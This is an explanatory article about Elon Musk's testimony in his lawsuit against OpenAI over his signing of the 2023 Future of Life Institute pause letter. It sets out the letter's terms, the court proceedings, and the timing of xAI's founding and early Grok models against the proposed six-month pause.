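# Elon Musk's testimony about signing the 2023 AI pause letter in his lawsuit against OpenAI

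## The lawsuit, the deposition and the companies involved

In March 2023 Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, signed an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the letter under the title "Pause Giant AI Experiments". That same month Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI. A year later he sued OpenAI, the maker of GPT-4, which gave OpenAI's lawyers the chance to question him under oath. Among other things, they wanted to know why he had signed the letter in the same month he incorporated xAI.

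OpenAI's lawyers raised the letter in a pretrial deposition in September 2025 and again in front of a jury in April 2026. In April, William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, asked why Musk had not disclosed his new company, xAI, and Musk replied that this was only an open, non-binding letter with hundreds of other signatures, according to TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. In that live blog's account, Musk signed shortly before he incorporated xAI, but in OpenAI's counterclaims (2025), he signed days afterward. The letter was a side issue in the case, which was about what OpenAI's founders had promised one another in 2015.

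### The companies and their models

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 it released GPT-4, a language model that, by OpenAI's count, took 67 times as much computing power to train as its 2020 predecessor, GPT-3. By the time of the trial, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion.

xAI began as a for-profit public benefit corporation, meaning a company that commits itself to some public purpose alongside its profits, but it gave up that status in 2024, as CNBC reported in August 2025. Its main product is Grok, a name that covers both a chatbot and the family of models that run it. The company has since changed hands and names: Musk folded it into SpaceX in February 2026 and rebranded it SpaceXAI in July, as KQED reported.

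### Musk at OpenAI, 2015 to 2018

Much of the detail about these years comes from OpenAI's counterclaims, which quote at length from Musk's emails but select them to hurt him. According to the counterclaims, Sam Altman, then at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, proposed an AI lab to Musk in May 2015. In July the two had dinner with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, and discussed whether a new lab could keep up with DeepMind, Google's AI company. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever launched OpenAI that December as a Delaware nonprofit. Musk became co-chair of the board and, OpenAI's lawyers say, pledged $1 billion. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017.

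By 2017 the founders had concluded that computing power would cost them billions of dollars a year, more than donors were likely to give, and they began to discuss a for-profit company that could raise money from investors. They argued over who would run it. OpenAI's lawyers allege that Musk demanded the job of chief executive and a majority of both the equity and the board. Sutskever objected in an email that this structure would let Musk become a dictator over advanced AI if he chose to.

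Musk did not deny on the stand that he had wanted a majority stake and four of the seven board seats. He said new shareholders would have diluted his control over time, much as they had at Tesla. OpenAI's side replied that he had given no assurance that he would ever give up his majority.

When the others refused, Musk told them to leave or carry on as a nonprofit, and then proposed that Tesla absorb OpenAI. They refused that too. He resigned from the board in February 2018, saying he would pursue AI at Tesla.

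OpenAI set up its for-profit arm the following year without him. The nonprofit's board controlled it, and investors' returns were capped, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021, then made a further deal in 2023. In 2025 OpenAI turned the arm into a public benefit corporation with no cap on investors' returns.

### What Musk claimed and what OpenAI answered

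Musk first sued in California state court on February 29, 2024. His main claim was that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, a 2015 email exchange with Altman and a blog post together formed a binding "Founding Agreement". OpenAI's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the facts Musk alleged, even if true, did not support a legal claim. He withdrew the suit on June 11, the day before the hearing on that request, and gave no reason.

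In August 2024, Musk filed a new suit in federal court, *Musk v. Altman*, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard in Oakland. The case expanded to include Microsoft as a defendant and theories ranging from antitrust to racketeering, then narrowed. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the claims that reached the jury were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, and a claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted them.

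A charitable trust, roughly, requires whoever accepts money for a charitable purpose to spend it on that purpose. Musk said he had given his money, time and reputation to a charity, and that Altman and Brockman had then let a profit-making company take most of its value while they enriched themselves. He testified that a for-profit arm was fine if it served the nonprofit, and that Microsoft's 2023 deal broke the promise but its 2019 and 2021 investments did not. He wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board, and he sought about $150 billion in damages.

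OpenAI's lawyers denied that anyone had promised Musk it would remain a nonprofit forever. They said he had been willing to see OpenAI make money as long as he controlled it, had left when he could not, and was now using the courts to hold back a competitor of xAI. On April 9, 2025, OpenAI filed counterclaims, which are claims a defendant brings against the plaintiff in the same lawsuit, against Musk and xAI. The filing alleges a campaign of harassment that included a $97.375 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets, which OpenAI called a sham. It also alleges that the pause letter was part of this campaign, because a pause would have stalled OpenAI while others, above all Musk, caught up.

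### Depositions and cross-examination

In a deposition, a lawyer questions a witness under oath before the trial, usually in an office with no judge present, to find out what the witness will say and commit them to it. A court reporter takes down every word, and there is often a camera. The witness's own lawyer can object, but the witness usually still has to answer. Sutskever sat for a deposition in this case in San Francisco on October 1, 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* gives a fair idea of how the questioning works. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asks small factual questions, one at a time, about a memo Sutskever had sent to some of OpenAI's directors, and gets mostly one-word answers.

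Deposition transcripts are not normally public. When one does become public, it is usually because a party attached pages of it to a court filing, which anyone can read unless the judge agrees to seal it. Parties make many such filings in the weeks before a trial, especially motions in limine. In *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the Supreme Court's definition of these as motions to exclude "anticipated prejudicial evidence before the evidence is actually offered". Parties sometimes also file them to get evidence admitted.

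Daily Journal's *Musk, OpenAI seek to bar each other's evidence for fraud trial* (2026) reported that in February 2026 both sides filed motions to exclude evidence. The transcript of Musk's deposition became public the same month. One of Musk's motions, which sought to exclude evidence about xAI and Grok, had fourteen exhibits, including deposition testimony. The judge later denied most of the sealing requests that accompanied the motions and allowed Musk to redact a single sentence.

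During cross-examination at trial, the opposing side's lawyer can read a witness's deposition answer aloud if the witness gives a different one in court. Federal rules also let a party use an opponent's deposition for any purpose, whether or not it contradicts the opponent's testimony at trial.

Savitt repeatedly confronted Musk with his deposition testimony on April 29, 2026. Musk had claimed in a 2023 tweet that he had given OpenAI $100 million. Savitt read out the passage of the September 2025 deposition in which Musk put the sum at $38 million in strict monetary terms, and Musk conceded that he had been mistaken about the larger figure. When Molo later played videos of other witnesses' depositions, Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors to weigh that testimony as if they were hearing it live.

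Cross-examiners like questions that allow only a yes or a no. Musk complained that Savitt's questions were "designed to trick me", but the judge made him answer several of them. A short answer under those conditions may be accurate and still leave out something the witness thought important, so it helps to know what the lawyer asked and whether Musk's own lawyer returned to the subject afterward.

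### Why his motives were open to question

On the face of it, it should not have mattered whether Musk sued as a disappointed donor or a jealous rival, because his motive had no bearing on whether Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust.

The case involved no signed contract, and OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that not one document supported Musk's story. Much therefore depended on what people remembered of conversations from eight or ten years earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no conclusive evidence after two weeks of testimony, and quoted Gonzalez Rogers as saying that the trial came down to whom the jurors would believe. In a trial like that, lawyers can ask about anything that bears on a witness's honesty, and money is the most common reason to doubt a witness.

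Musk had tried to keep xAI's business out of the trial. At a hearing in March 2026, the judge told his side that he was asking for billions of dollars that he could use to compete with OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's motives fair game in upcoming OpenAI trial, judge says* (2026). Her written ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), put his credibility and possible financial incentives "directly at issue", though she refused to allow a mini-trial about xAI. Musk's lawyers later said he would donate any damages to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The judge said he was either claiming the billions or had no case, and she would not let his lawyers tell the jury that he was not asking for money.

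The defendants also argued that the court should reject Musk's claims because he had done what he was complaining about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. This is the "unclean hands" defense, which holds that someone who asks a court for a remedy based on fairness should have acted fairly in the same matter. Musk's company xAI was an obvious example to use against him. He had told the jury that AI would be safe only in the hands of people who did not need to make money from it, and then had to agree that xAI was a for-profit company and carried the same safety risk.

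Over hours of questions, Savitt suggested that Musk worried about the danger of AI most when somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. Savitt did not dispute that advanced AI might be dangerous. The pause letter could support either side's argument. Musk might have signed it because he had been worried about AI for years, having warned people about it and, he says, raised it with President Obama in 2015. He might also have signed it because he was starting late and wanted time to catch up with the leader. The jury did not have to decide between these motives because it rejected the suit as filed too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

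### Main dates

- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4. Musk incorporates xAI in Nevada and signs the pause letter.
- **July 12, 2023:** Musk announces xAI publicly.
- **February 29, 2024:** Musk sues OpenAI in California state court. He withdraws the suit in June and files the federal one in August.
- **April 9, 2025:** OpenAI files its counterclaims against Musk and xAI.
- **September 2025:** OpenAI's lawyers take Musk's deposition.
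- **February 2026:** The transcript of the deposition becomes public.
- **April 28 to 30, 2026:** Musk testifies before the jury in Oakland.
- **May 18, 2026:** The jury finds for OpenAI, and Gonzalez Rogers adopts its verdict.

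## What the March 2023 pause letter asked for

Musk was right to tell the jury that the pause letter was not binding. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was a public appeal of a little under 600 words, and anyone could add a name to it on the institute's website. It is dated March 22, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, but Reuters and Fortune did not report on it until March 29. The date on the letter therefore does not show when Musk signed it.

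### The request, clause by clause

FLI's staff began their case for a pause by writing that AI labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. They raised the dangers as questions about propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control over civilization. They wrote that unelected technology executives should not decide these questions.

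FLI's letter also quoted a recent OpenAI statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models. The letter responded, "That point is now."

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked "all AI labs" to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" immediately and for at least six months. Training, in which a model learns from data, takes enormous computing power for the largest models. Companies could go on selling and running models they had already trained, including GPT-4. FLI wrote in the letter that it did not mean a pause on AI development in general. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), first posted on March 31, repeats the point and adds that the call concerned only "a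 very small pool of actors" able to train such systems. FLI noted there that its answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, so they are a poor guide to what Musk meant.

The letter called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", so a lab could not have met the request by quietly deciding to wait. It also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly, so people who signed were endorsing more than a voluntary pause.

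FLI wanted the labs to spend the pause working with independent experts on shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Systems that followed the protocols had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a very high standard whose wording comes from criminal trials. The footnote to that phrase cites a much milder principle from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries: AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk".

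Labs were also to redirect their research toward making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy, and to help policymakers build up the regulation of AI. FLI's list for policymakers was long:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar tools for telling real material from synthetic
- auditing and certification
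- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research
- institutions to deal with economic and political disruption

FLI conceded in its FAQ that this work would take longer than six months. The letter does not require the work to be finished before the pause ends, and it sets no other condition for ending it. The closest it comes is an earlier sentence saying that developers should build powerful AI only once there is confidence that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable.

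### What the text left open

The letter's largest gap is that it includes no measure of what would make a system "more powerful" than GPT-4. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, raised this problem within days, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

FLI wrote in its FAQ that the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of total computation, which it said most researchers regarded as a good proxy for how powerful the resulting system would be. This has a practical advantage over test scores, since a lab can plan how much computation it will use but learns how well a model performs only after training it. However, FLI gave no number. Setting the threshold at GPT-4's level would have required knowing how much computation GPT-4 took, and Gary Marcus, a New York University professor who signed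 the letter, complained that same week that the big companies were becoming more and more secretive.

The letter also contains nothing about new companies, including founding a lab, hiring researchers, raising money or buying chips. Read literally, it would have let a company with no model do all of these things and then train a model up to the level of GPT-4. The company would have had to stop only if it reached that level before the pause ended.

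On a stricter reading, anyone who founds a company to build ever-larger models is entering the "dangerous race" that the signatories called for a step back from. "All key actors" could include a newcomer with enough money, but FLI's own explanation referred to a small pool of actors who already had the capability, which would exclude a newcomer. The wording favors the literal reading, though a signatory could follow the wording and still act against the letter's purpose.

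FLI also did not specify who would verify the pause or whether a lab had to abandon a training run already under way.

### Who wrote it and who signed it

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits. Bengio is one of the founders of modern AI research, and Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later appeared as Musk's expert witness against OpenAI. According to FLI, the other signatories did not help draft the letter and learned of it only when asked to sign. Max Tegmark, a physicist and FLI's president at the time, told Reuters that Musk had no role in the drafting.

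Kahn (2023), writing in Fortune on March 29, reported more than 1,100 signatures, and Reuters reported more than 1,800 two days later. By September 2023 FLI claimed more than 30,000, and its website listed 31,810 in August 2026. Besides Musk, early signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, historian Yuval Noah Harari, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and researchers at Google's DeepMind.

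Some of the early signatures were fake. FLI had circulated the letter under embargo, but somebody shared it on social media early, and people maliciously added others' names to the list. FLI said on March 31 that it had improved its checks and that every signatory at the top of the list was genuine. That assurance did not cover the thousands of names below them, so the total is only a rough measure of support. Musk's signature is not in doubt, since he answered questions about it under oath.

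Some signatories did not fully agree with the letter. Marcus said it was imperfect but right in spirit, according to KSL's *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*. PetaPixel's *Elon Musk and Tech Experts Call for a Pause on ‘Dangerous’ AI* (2023) reproduced a tweet by Emad Mostaque, a signatory who ran Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He wrote that he did not agree with everything in the letter and that the call was "only for largest models". Bengio backed the six-month pause outright. Musk predicted that the leading developers would ignore the warning, "but at least it was said".

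### Musk's money and his advisory role

Musk had supported FLI since its first year. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) announced his gift for a worldwide research program on keeping AI beneficial. In 2021 his charity, the Musk Foundation, gave FLI another $4 million, according to a tax filing cited in *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (Alexander, 2022). Musk was also an adviser to FLI at the time of Alexander's report.

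These ties made it easy to see the letter as Musk's project, and the first press coverage encouraged that view. On March 29, Reuters reported, citing the European Union's register of lobbying organizations, that the Musk Foundation was one of FLI's three main funders. On March 31, it described the foundation as FLI's primary donor, but later corrected the story to call it a major donor.

FLI depended on Musk even less by then than the correction suggests. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. The Musk Foundation's gift that year was less than 1% of that. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes Buterin as its largest donor by far, and puts part of his gift in an endowment meant to secure its independence. The claim that no outside donor influences FLI's positions comes from FLI itself, but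 an organization with that much money had little reason to publish a letter as a favor to Musk. FLI now refuses donations from AI companies and names SpaceXAI as one it would turn down.

### Objections and replies in 2023

Several of the sharpest critics were people whose work FLI had cited. Mitchell co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the risks of large language models and one of 12 pieces of research that Reuters counted in the letter's notes. She said the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited FLI's supporters, while ignoring harm that AI was already doing. Her co-author Emily Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, of the University of Connecticut, had argued in her cited paper that existing AI could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war, even without human-level intelligence.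 She thought it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a warning about misinformation, given reports that it had increased on Twitter since he bought the company.

Tegmark answered that both short-term and long-term risks deserved attention, and that citing researchers in support of one sentence did not imply that they endorsed the whole letter. FLI listed discrimination, misinformation and job losses among the present harms it cared about. Its proposals for auditing and liability, which apply to systems already in use, would have helped with these harms, but the pause would not have, because it left those systems running.

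Other critics thought FLI was exaggerating what AI could do. Johanna Björklund, an AI researcher at Umeå University, said such statements were meant to create hype and worry people, and that transparency rules would be better than pulling "the handbrake". FLI replied that it was assuming AI able to match the best humans at almost any task was possible and might come sooner than many expected, but admitted it could be wrong. By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects misaligned AI to kill everyone, objected that six months was far too short and the pause should be indefinite.

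FLI believed that the AI labs would like to pause but felt they could not while their rivals carried on. A public commitment by all of them, it thought, would remove that pressure. As a precedent, FLI cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different sources. Scientists had halted some experiments over safety concerns, and the conference produced rules that let the research resume. Bill Gates, however, said that asking one particular group to pause would not solve the challenges.

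Altman did not sign the letter. In April 2023 he said that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also said that an earlier version had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5, which it was not and would not be "for some time". He was describing OpenAI's plans, not making a promise. But if OpenAI had no plans to train a more powerful model in the next six months, a six-month pause would have affected it little, which would weaken its later claim that a pause would have stalled it.

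In the first week after the letter came out, some people already suspected that Musk wanted to slow a competitor. Tegmark raised the suspicion himself with Reuters, calling it "quite hilarious" and saying the campaign was "not about one company". His answer is good evidence of why FLI wrote the letter but weaker evidence of why Musk signed it. Musk had not yet told the public about xAI.

The criticism became more pointed after Musk announced xAI in July 2023. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman said he looked "a little bit askance" at a person who signed a letter calling for a pause while trying to speed up his own effort, Fortune (2023) reported. Hoffman was not a neutral observer, since he had sat on OpenAI's board and co-founded another AI company, Inflection AI.

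FLI told people worried about rival countries that six months was too short for others to catch up, and that nobody would win by building a system that might be uncontrollable. But six months was the minimum, and the moratorium that governments were to impose had no stated limit. A pause that applied only above GPT-4 would also have stopped OpenAI from training a more powerful model while the labs behind it kept working toward GPT-4's level. Any of those labs stood to gain some ground, whatever its owner's reasons for signing. How much depended on what OpenAI would otherwise have trained during the pause.

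### No lab paused

No lab stopped training in response to the letter, and no government imposed a moratorium. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledged in its newsletter that a pause "never materialized" and that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified. FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre agreed after a year, writing in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had sped up and were investing vast sums in the infrastructure to train still larger systems. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

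Governments did act in other ways during that first year. President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the US government. Britain held a summit on AI safety at which 28 countries signed a declaration promising to cooperate, and the European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act. Aguirre welcomed all three but still considered the most powerful systems largely ungoverned. It is hard to know how much the letter contributed to these actions, because the EU was drafting its law before FLI called for a pause, and GPT-4 was also drawing attention to AI when the letter appeared.

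The signatories disagreed about how well the letter had worked, partly because they had wanted different things from it. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), Tallinn, who sits on FLI's board, said he had supported the letter to make experts' growing fears known and to see how people would respond. He called the results "mindblowing". Marcus saw a lot of talk and photo opportunities, but no new laws and no major company that had committed to being open about its training data.

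FLI has since changed what it asks for. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely. The statement drops the two features of the pause letter that had caused the most trouble in 2023, a fixed number of months and a comparison with a particular model. The new terms are vague in the same way, since somebody would have to judge when scientists broadly agreed. Bengio, Wozniak and Harari signed both documents, and by August 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

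Russell distinguished the 2025 statement from the pause letter. According to The Decoder, he said the statement was a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense." The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director had defended the pause letter in 2023, described the statement as building on the letter.

The companies' public position has also changed. In September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development of their models within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Later that month, FLI welcomed world leaders' calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination, but said the urgency of the situation required "practical solutions".

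## How Musk founded xAI in 2023 and whether that broke the letter's terms

Musk already had an AI company when he signed the pause letter. X.AI Corp. was formed on March 9, 2023, according to *Filing History* (2023), a page on SilverFlume, Nevada's online business portal. FLI dated its letter March 22, thirteen days later.

### Which came first

Musk incorporated xAI on March 9, almost two weeks before the date on the letter, but TechYes's live blog of the trial says he signed shortly before incorporating. For that to be right, the letter would have had to name GPT-4 as its threshold before OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14. The blog's writer may have been thinking of xAI's public announcement in July, which came after Musk signed.

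Musk signed the letter no later than March 28. *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023), published in Time at 12:01 a.m. New York time on March 29, named him as a signatory. He therefore signed less than three weeks after xAI was incorporated. OpenAI's lawyers got the order right in their counterclaims, but their phrase "days after" probably makes the gap sound shorter than it was.

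Musk's company was already registered when he signed the letter, and he was its sole director. This matters for the question Savitt asked him at trial, about why he had not disclosed the company. If he had signed first, he would have had only a plan to disclose.

But OpenAI's lawyers overreach in two places. They call the incorporation "clandestine", though anyone can search Nevada's register. They also write that Musk could not tolerate OpenAI's success and set out to build a competitor, and they cite the acclaim for GPT-4 as part of that success. Musk formed the company five days before GPT-4 came out, so the model's reviews cannot have prompted him, though ChatGPT's popularity might have.

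A filing is also weak evidence of a working AI lab. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reported that the company had authorized 100 million shares and that its secretary was Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's personal fortune. In September 2017, while the founders of OpenAI were arguing over control, Musk had Birchall register a Delaware company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, according to OpenAI's counterclaims. The other founders rejected the plan. There would be little to argue about if Musk had again gone no further than registering a company in March 2023.

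### From the filing to the launch

Reporters found the Nevada filing on Friday, April 14, just over two weeks after the letter became public. eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* called the company an apparent rival to OpenAI and noted that Musk had just called for a pause. The Las Vegas television station KTNV confirmed the filing date in *Elon Musk files Nevada business formation for 'X.AI'* and noted that Musk had not commented on the filing.

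By then Musk was courting investors in SpaceX and Tesla, Silicon Republic reported, citing other news reports. Business Insider had reported a week earlier that he had recently bought 10,000 graphics processing units, the chips that AI labs use to train their models. The word "recently" doesn't establish whether he bought them before or after he signed the letter. He also owned Twitter, which could have used the chips, so the purchase does not prove that xAI was preparing to train a model. But it does make it hard to believe that the company existed only on paper.

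Musk confirmed the plan in April, when he said he was going to launch an AI company to rival Microsoft and Google, as Blue Mountain Eagle's *Elon Musk Had a Monumental Week* later reported. He said this in an interview with Tucker Carlson on Fox News. His plan was therefore public by the end of April, although the company had no product and he had not formally launched it.

This weakens another of OpenAI's complaints about that spring. Its lawyers allege that a few weeks after the letter, Musk's personal lawyer demanded confidential OpenAI documents, presenting Musk as a worried former donor and director and never mentioning that he was building a competitor. They say that when OpenAI asked for the usual restrictions on using the documents, the lawyer threatened that it would "regret this conversation". They add that Musk attacked OpenAI on national television two weeks after he got access.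 That CNBC interview was in mid-May, so he got access around the start of May. By then the Nevada filing had been in the news for a couple of weeks. OpenAI's lawyers may fairly object that Musk's side did not mention his company, but it was not much of a secret.

In the CNBC interview, Musk objected that OpenAI had changed from a nonprofit into a for-profit business, and compared it to an organization that sets out to save the Amazon rainforest and becomes a lumber company. His own AI company, xAI, was for-profit from its first day. Nevada's register lists its founding document as "Articles of Incorporation-For-Profit".

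OpenAI's lawyers allege that Musk recruited researchers between March and July with the promise of a rival to OpenAI. They do not name the researchers or give dates, but the allegation is plausible because he had a team when he announced xAI on July 12. If the lawyers are right, he was hiring for a competitor during months when he and the letter's other signatories had asked the leading labs to pause.

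### What Musk said at the launch

Musk gave his main explanation on the evening of the announcement, in an hour-long audio discussion on Twitter with Congressmen Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher. He said he would "press pause" on really advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*. So he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way".

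Musk's idea of a good way was to train an AI to be as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He expected an AI that wanted to understand the universe to be "pro-humanity", because humanity is more interesting than its absence. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI directly, because someone would have to choose whose morality to use, and that morality could be reversed, which he called an "inversion problem". The step from curiosity to goodwill is weak, because people study many things that interest them without treating them well.

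Wanting everyone to stop is consistent with refusing to stop alone. FLI had made much the same point about the labs. Many people in the industry also agreed with Musk that a pause was unlikely, and Fortune (2023) collected several of their views in June. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it "sort of a collective action problem", and Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI startup Cohere, said the idea was "not plausibly implementable". A pause might have hurt both men's businesses. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google that year to warn about AI, had less to lose, and he also thought the call made no sense, because the research would happen in China if it did not happen in the United States.

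When the letter came out, Musk predicted that the leading developers would ignore it, so he did not invent his pessimism later to excuse xAI. In June, according to the Fortune article, he said he had not thought anyone would agree to a pause. In November, more than seven months after the letter and one day after xAI released its first chatbot to a small group of users, someone on X (the renamed Twitter) challenged him about the letter. He replied that he had signed "knowing it was futile" and had just wanted to be "on record as recommending a pause", according to *Meet Grok* (Pringle, 2023).

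Musk formed xAI before FLI published the request, so he cannot have been reacting to the labs' refusal to pause. The July explanation therefore gets the sequence wrong when it presents xAI as a fallback. He may have decided in advance that the labs would refuse, which fits his remark in November. In that case, he recommended a pause that he did not expect while preparing for the labs to continue.

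His views on regulation are harder to reconcile with the letter, which called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. In July, when no lab had paused after more than three months, Musk suggested that policymakers spend a few years learning about AI, then begin oversight in consultation with the industry. He also liked the idea of a self-regulatory body similar to the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group. In the same discussion, he predicted AI "smarter than any human at anything" within five or six years. By that forecast, perhaps half of the remaining time would have passed before government oversight began.

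### The first Grok models and the six-month window

Six months from the date on the letter was September 22, 2023. Counting from its public release on March 29 gives September 29, which doesn't change the result.

xAI certainly trained models during those months. In xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), dated November 3, the company described two. It trained Grok-0, a prototype with 33 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), after announcing itself in July. It then spent about two months on the improvements that led to Grok-1, the model behind the first Grok chatbot. Two months back from November 3 is early September, so xAI did roughly the first three weeks of that work inside the window and the rest after it had closed.

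Training was not enough to cross the letter's line, however. The model also had to be more powerful than GPT-4, and by xAI's own figures neither of these was. The company published the following scores, in percent:

| Test | Grok-0 | Grok-1 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (school math word problems) | 56.8 | 62.9 | 57.1 | 92.0 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 65.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
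| HumanEval (writing Python code) | 39.7 | 63.2 | 48.1 | 67.0 |
| MATH (harder school mathematics) | 15.7 | 23.9 | 23.5 | 42.5 |
| Hungarian high school math final, May 2023 | 37 | 59 | 41 | 68 |

xAI added the Hungarian exam because the other tests were available on the web, where its models might have picked up the answers during training. The exam came out after the company had collected its data, and staff graded the answers by hand.

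xAI reported that Grok-1 scored below GPT-4 on all five tests, even though a company advertising a new product had every reason to choose tests on which Grok-1 did well. Grok-1 came close to GPT-4 only at writing code, and was 29 points behind on word problems. It beat GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on every test, though by less than half a point on MATH.

FLI had suggested total computation as another measure of a model's power besides test scores, and it can be roughly estimated for Grok-0. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of a word in the training data). By that rule, Meta's LLaMA 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. xAI said Grok-0 used half of LLaMA 2's training resources, which would be about 4.2 × 10²³. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens,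 took about 3.2 × 10²³, and OpenAI puts GPT-4 at 67 times GPT-3, or about 2.1 × 10²⁵.

By those numbers, GPT-4 took about fifty times as much computation to train as Grok-0. "Training resources" is a loose phrase, but even if the estimate is off by a factor of ten, Grok-0 still used far less computation than GPT-4. xAI gave no comparable figure for Grok-1, saying only that the models that outperformed it, including GPT-4, had used significantly more data and computing power.

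It is very unlikely that xAI held back a stronger model than Grok. The company called Grok "the best we could do with 2 months of training", and it had no obvious reason to launch with a weaker model than it had. xAI therefore very probably trained nothing above the letter's threshold during the pause it called for.

xAI did not claim to have a model that was better overall than GPT-4 until it announced Grok-2 in August 2024, almost eleven months after the six-month pause would have ended. In 2025, Grok 3 outscored GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, on all three tests in one comparison, according to *Grok 3 Scales Up*. The six-month pause Musk signed would not have covered any model xAI made, though a government moratorium, which the letter left open-ended, would have covered Grok-2 if it had lasted two years.

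The letter's pause, even if strictly enforced, also would not have changed xAI's plans. The company had no model when the window opened, and six weeks after it closed, xAI's model was still well short of GPT-4. xAI stayed within the letter's limit because it had started late, and there is no sign that it held anything back. Its compliance is therefore weak evidence of Musk's sincerity. For the same reason, OpenAI's lawyers could later allege that a pause would have stalled OpenAI and helped Musk.

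### The letter's aim

The signatories wanted more than a limit on model size. The letter described the pause as "a stepping back from the dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", a line quoted in Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023). Musk's company joined that race, and two days after announcing xAI, he said on Twitter that it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, according to *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’* (McBride and Metz, 2023).

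A new competitor can defeat the letter's aim without breaking any of its terms. If labs are afraid to pause while their rivals keep going, each new lab makes the problem worse. One more company has to agree to any pause, and the existing labs can point to one more rival as a reason not to stop. A new lab doesn't need the best model to have this effect, only money, chips and a credible promise to catch up, all of which Musk could supply.

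xAI was planning to catch up from the start. In the Grok announcement it said it was preparing for its "next jump in model capabilities", which would require training runs on tens of thousands of chips. Soon afterward it disclosed plans to raise at least $1 billion, The Decoder reported. By OpenAI's account, xAI went on to build a data center with 100,000 Nvidia chips in three months, some of which Musk diverted from Tesla, and he planned to expand it to more than a million. OpenAI was hardly standing still during this time, but that is how races go.

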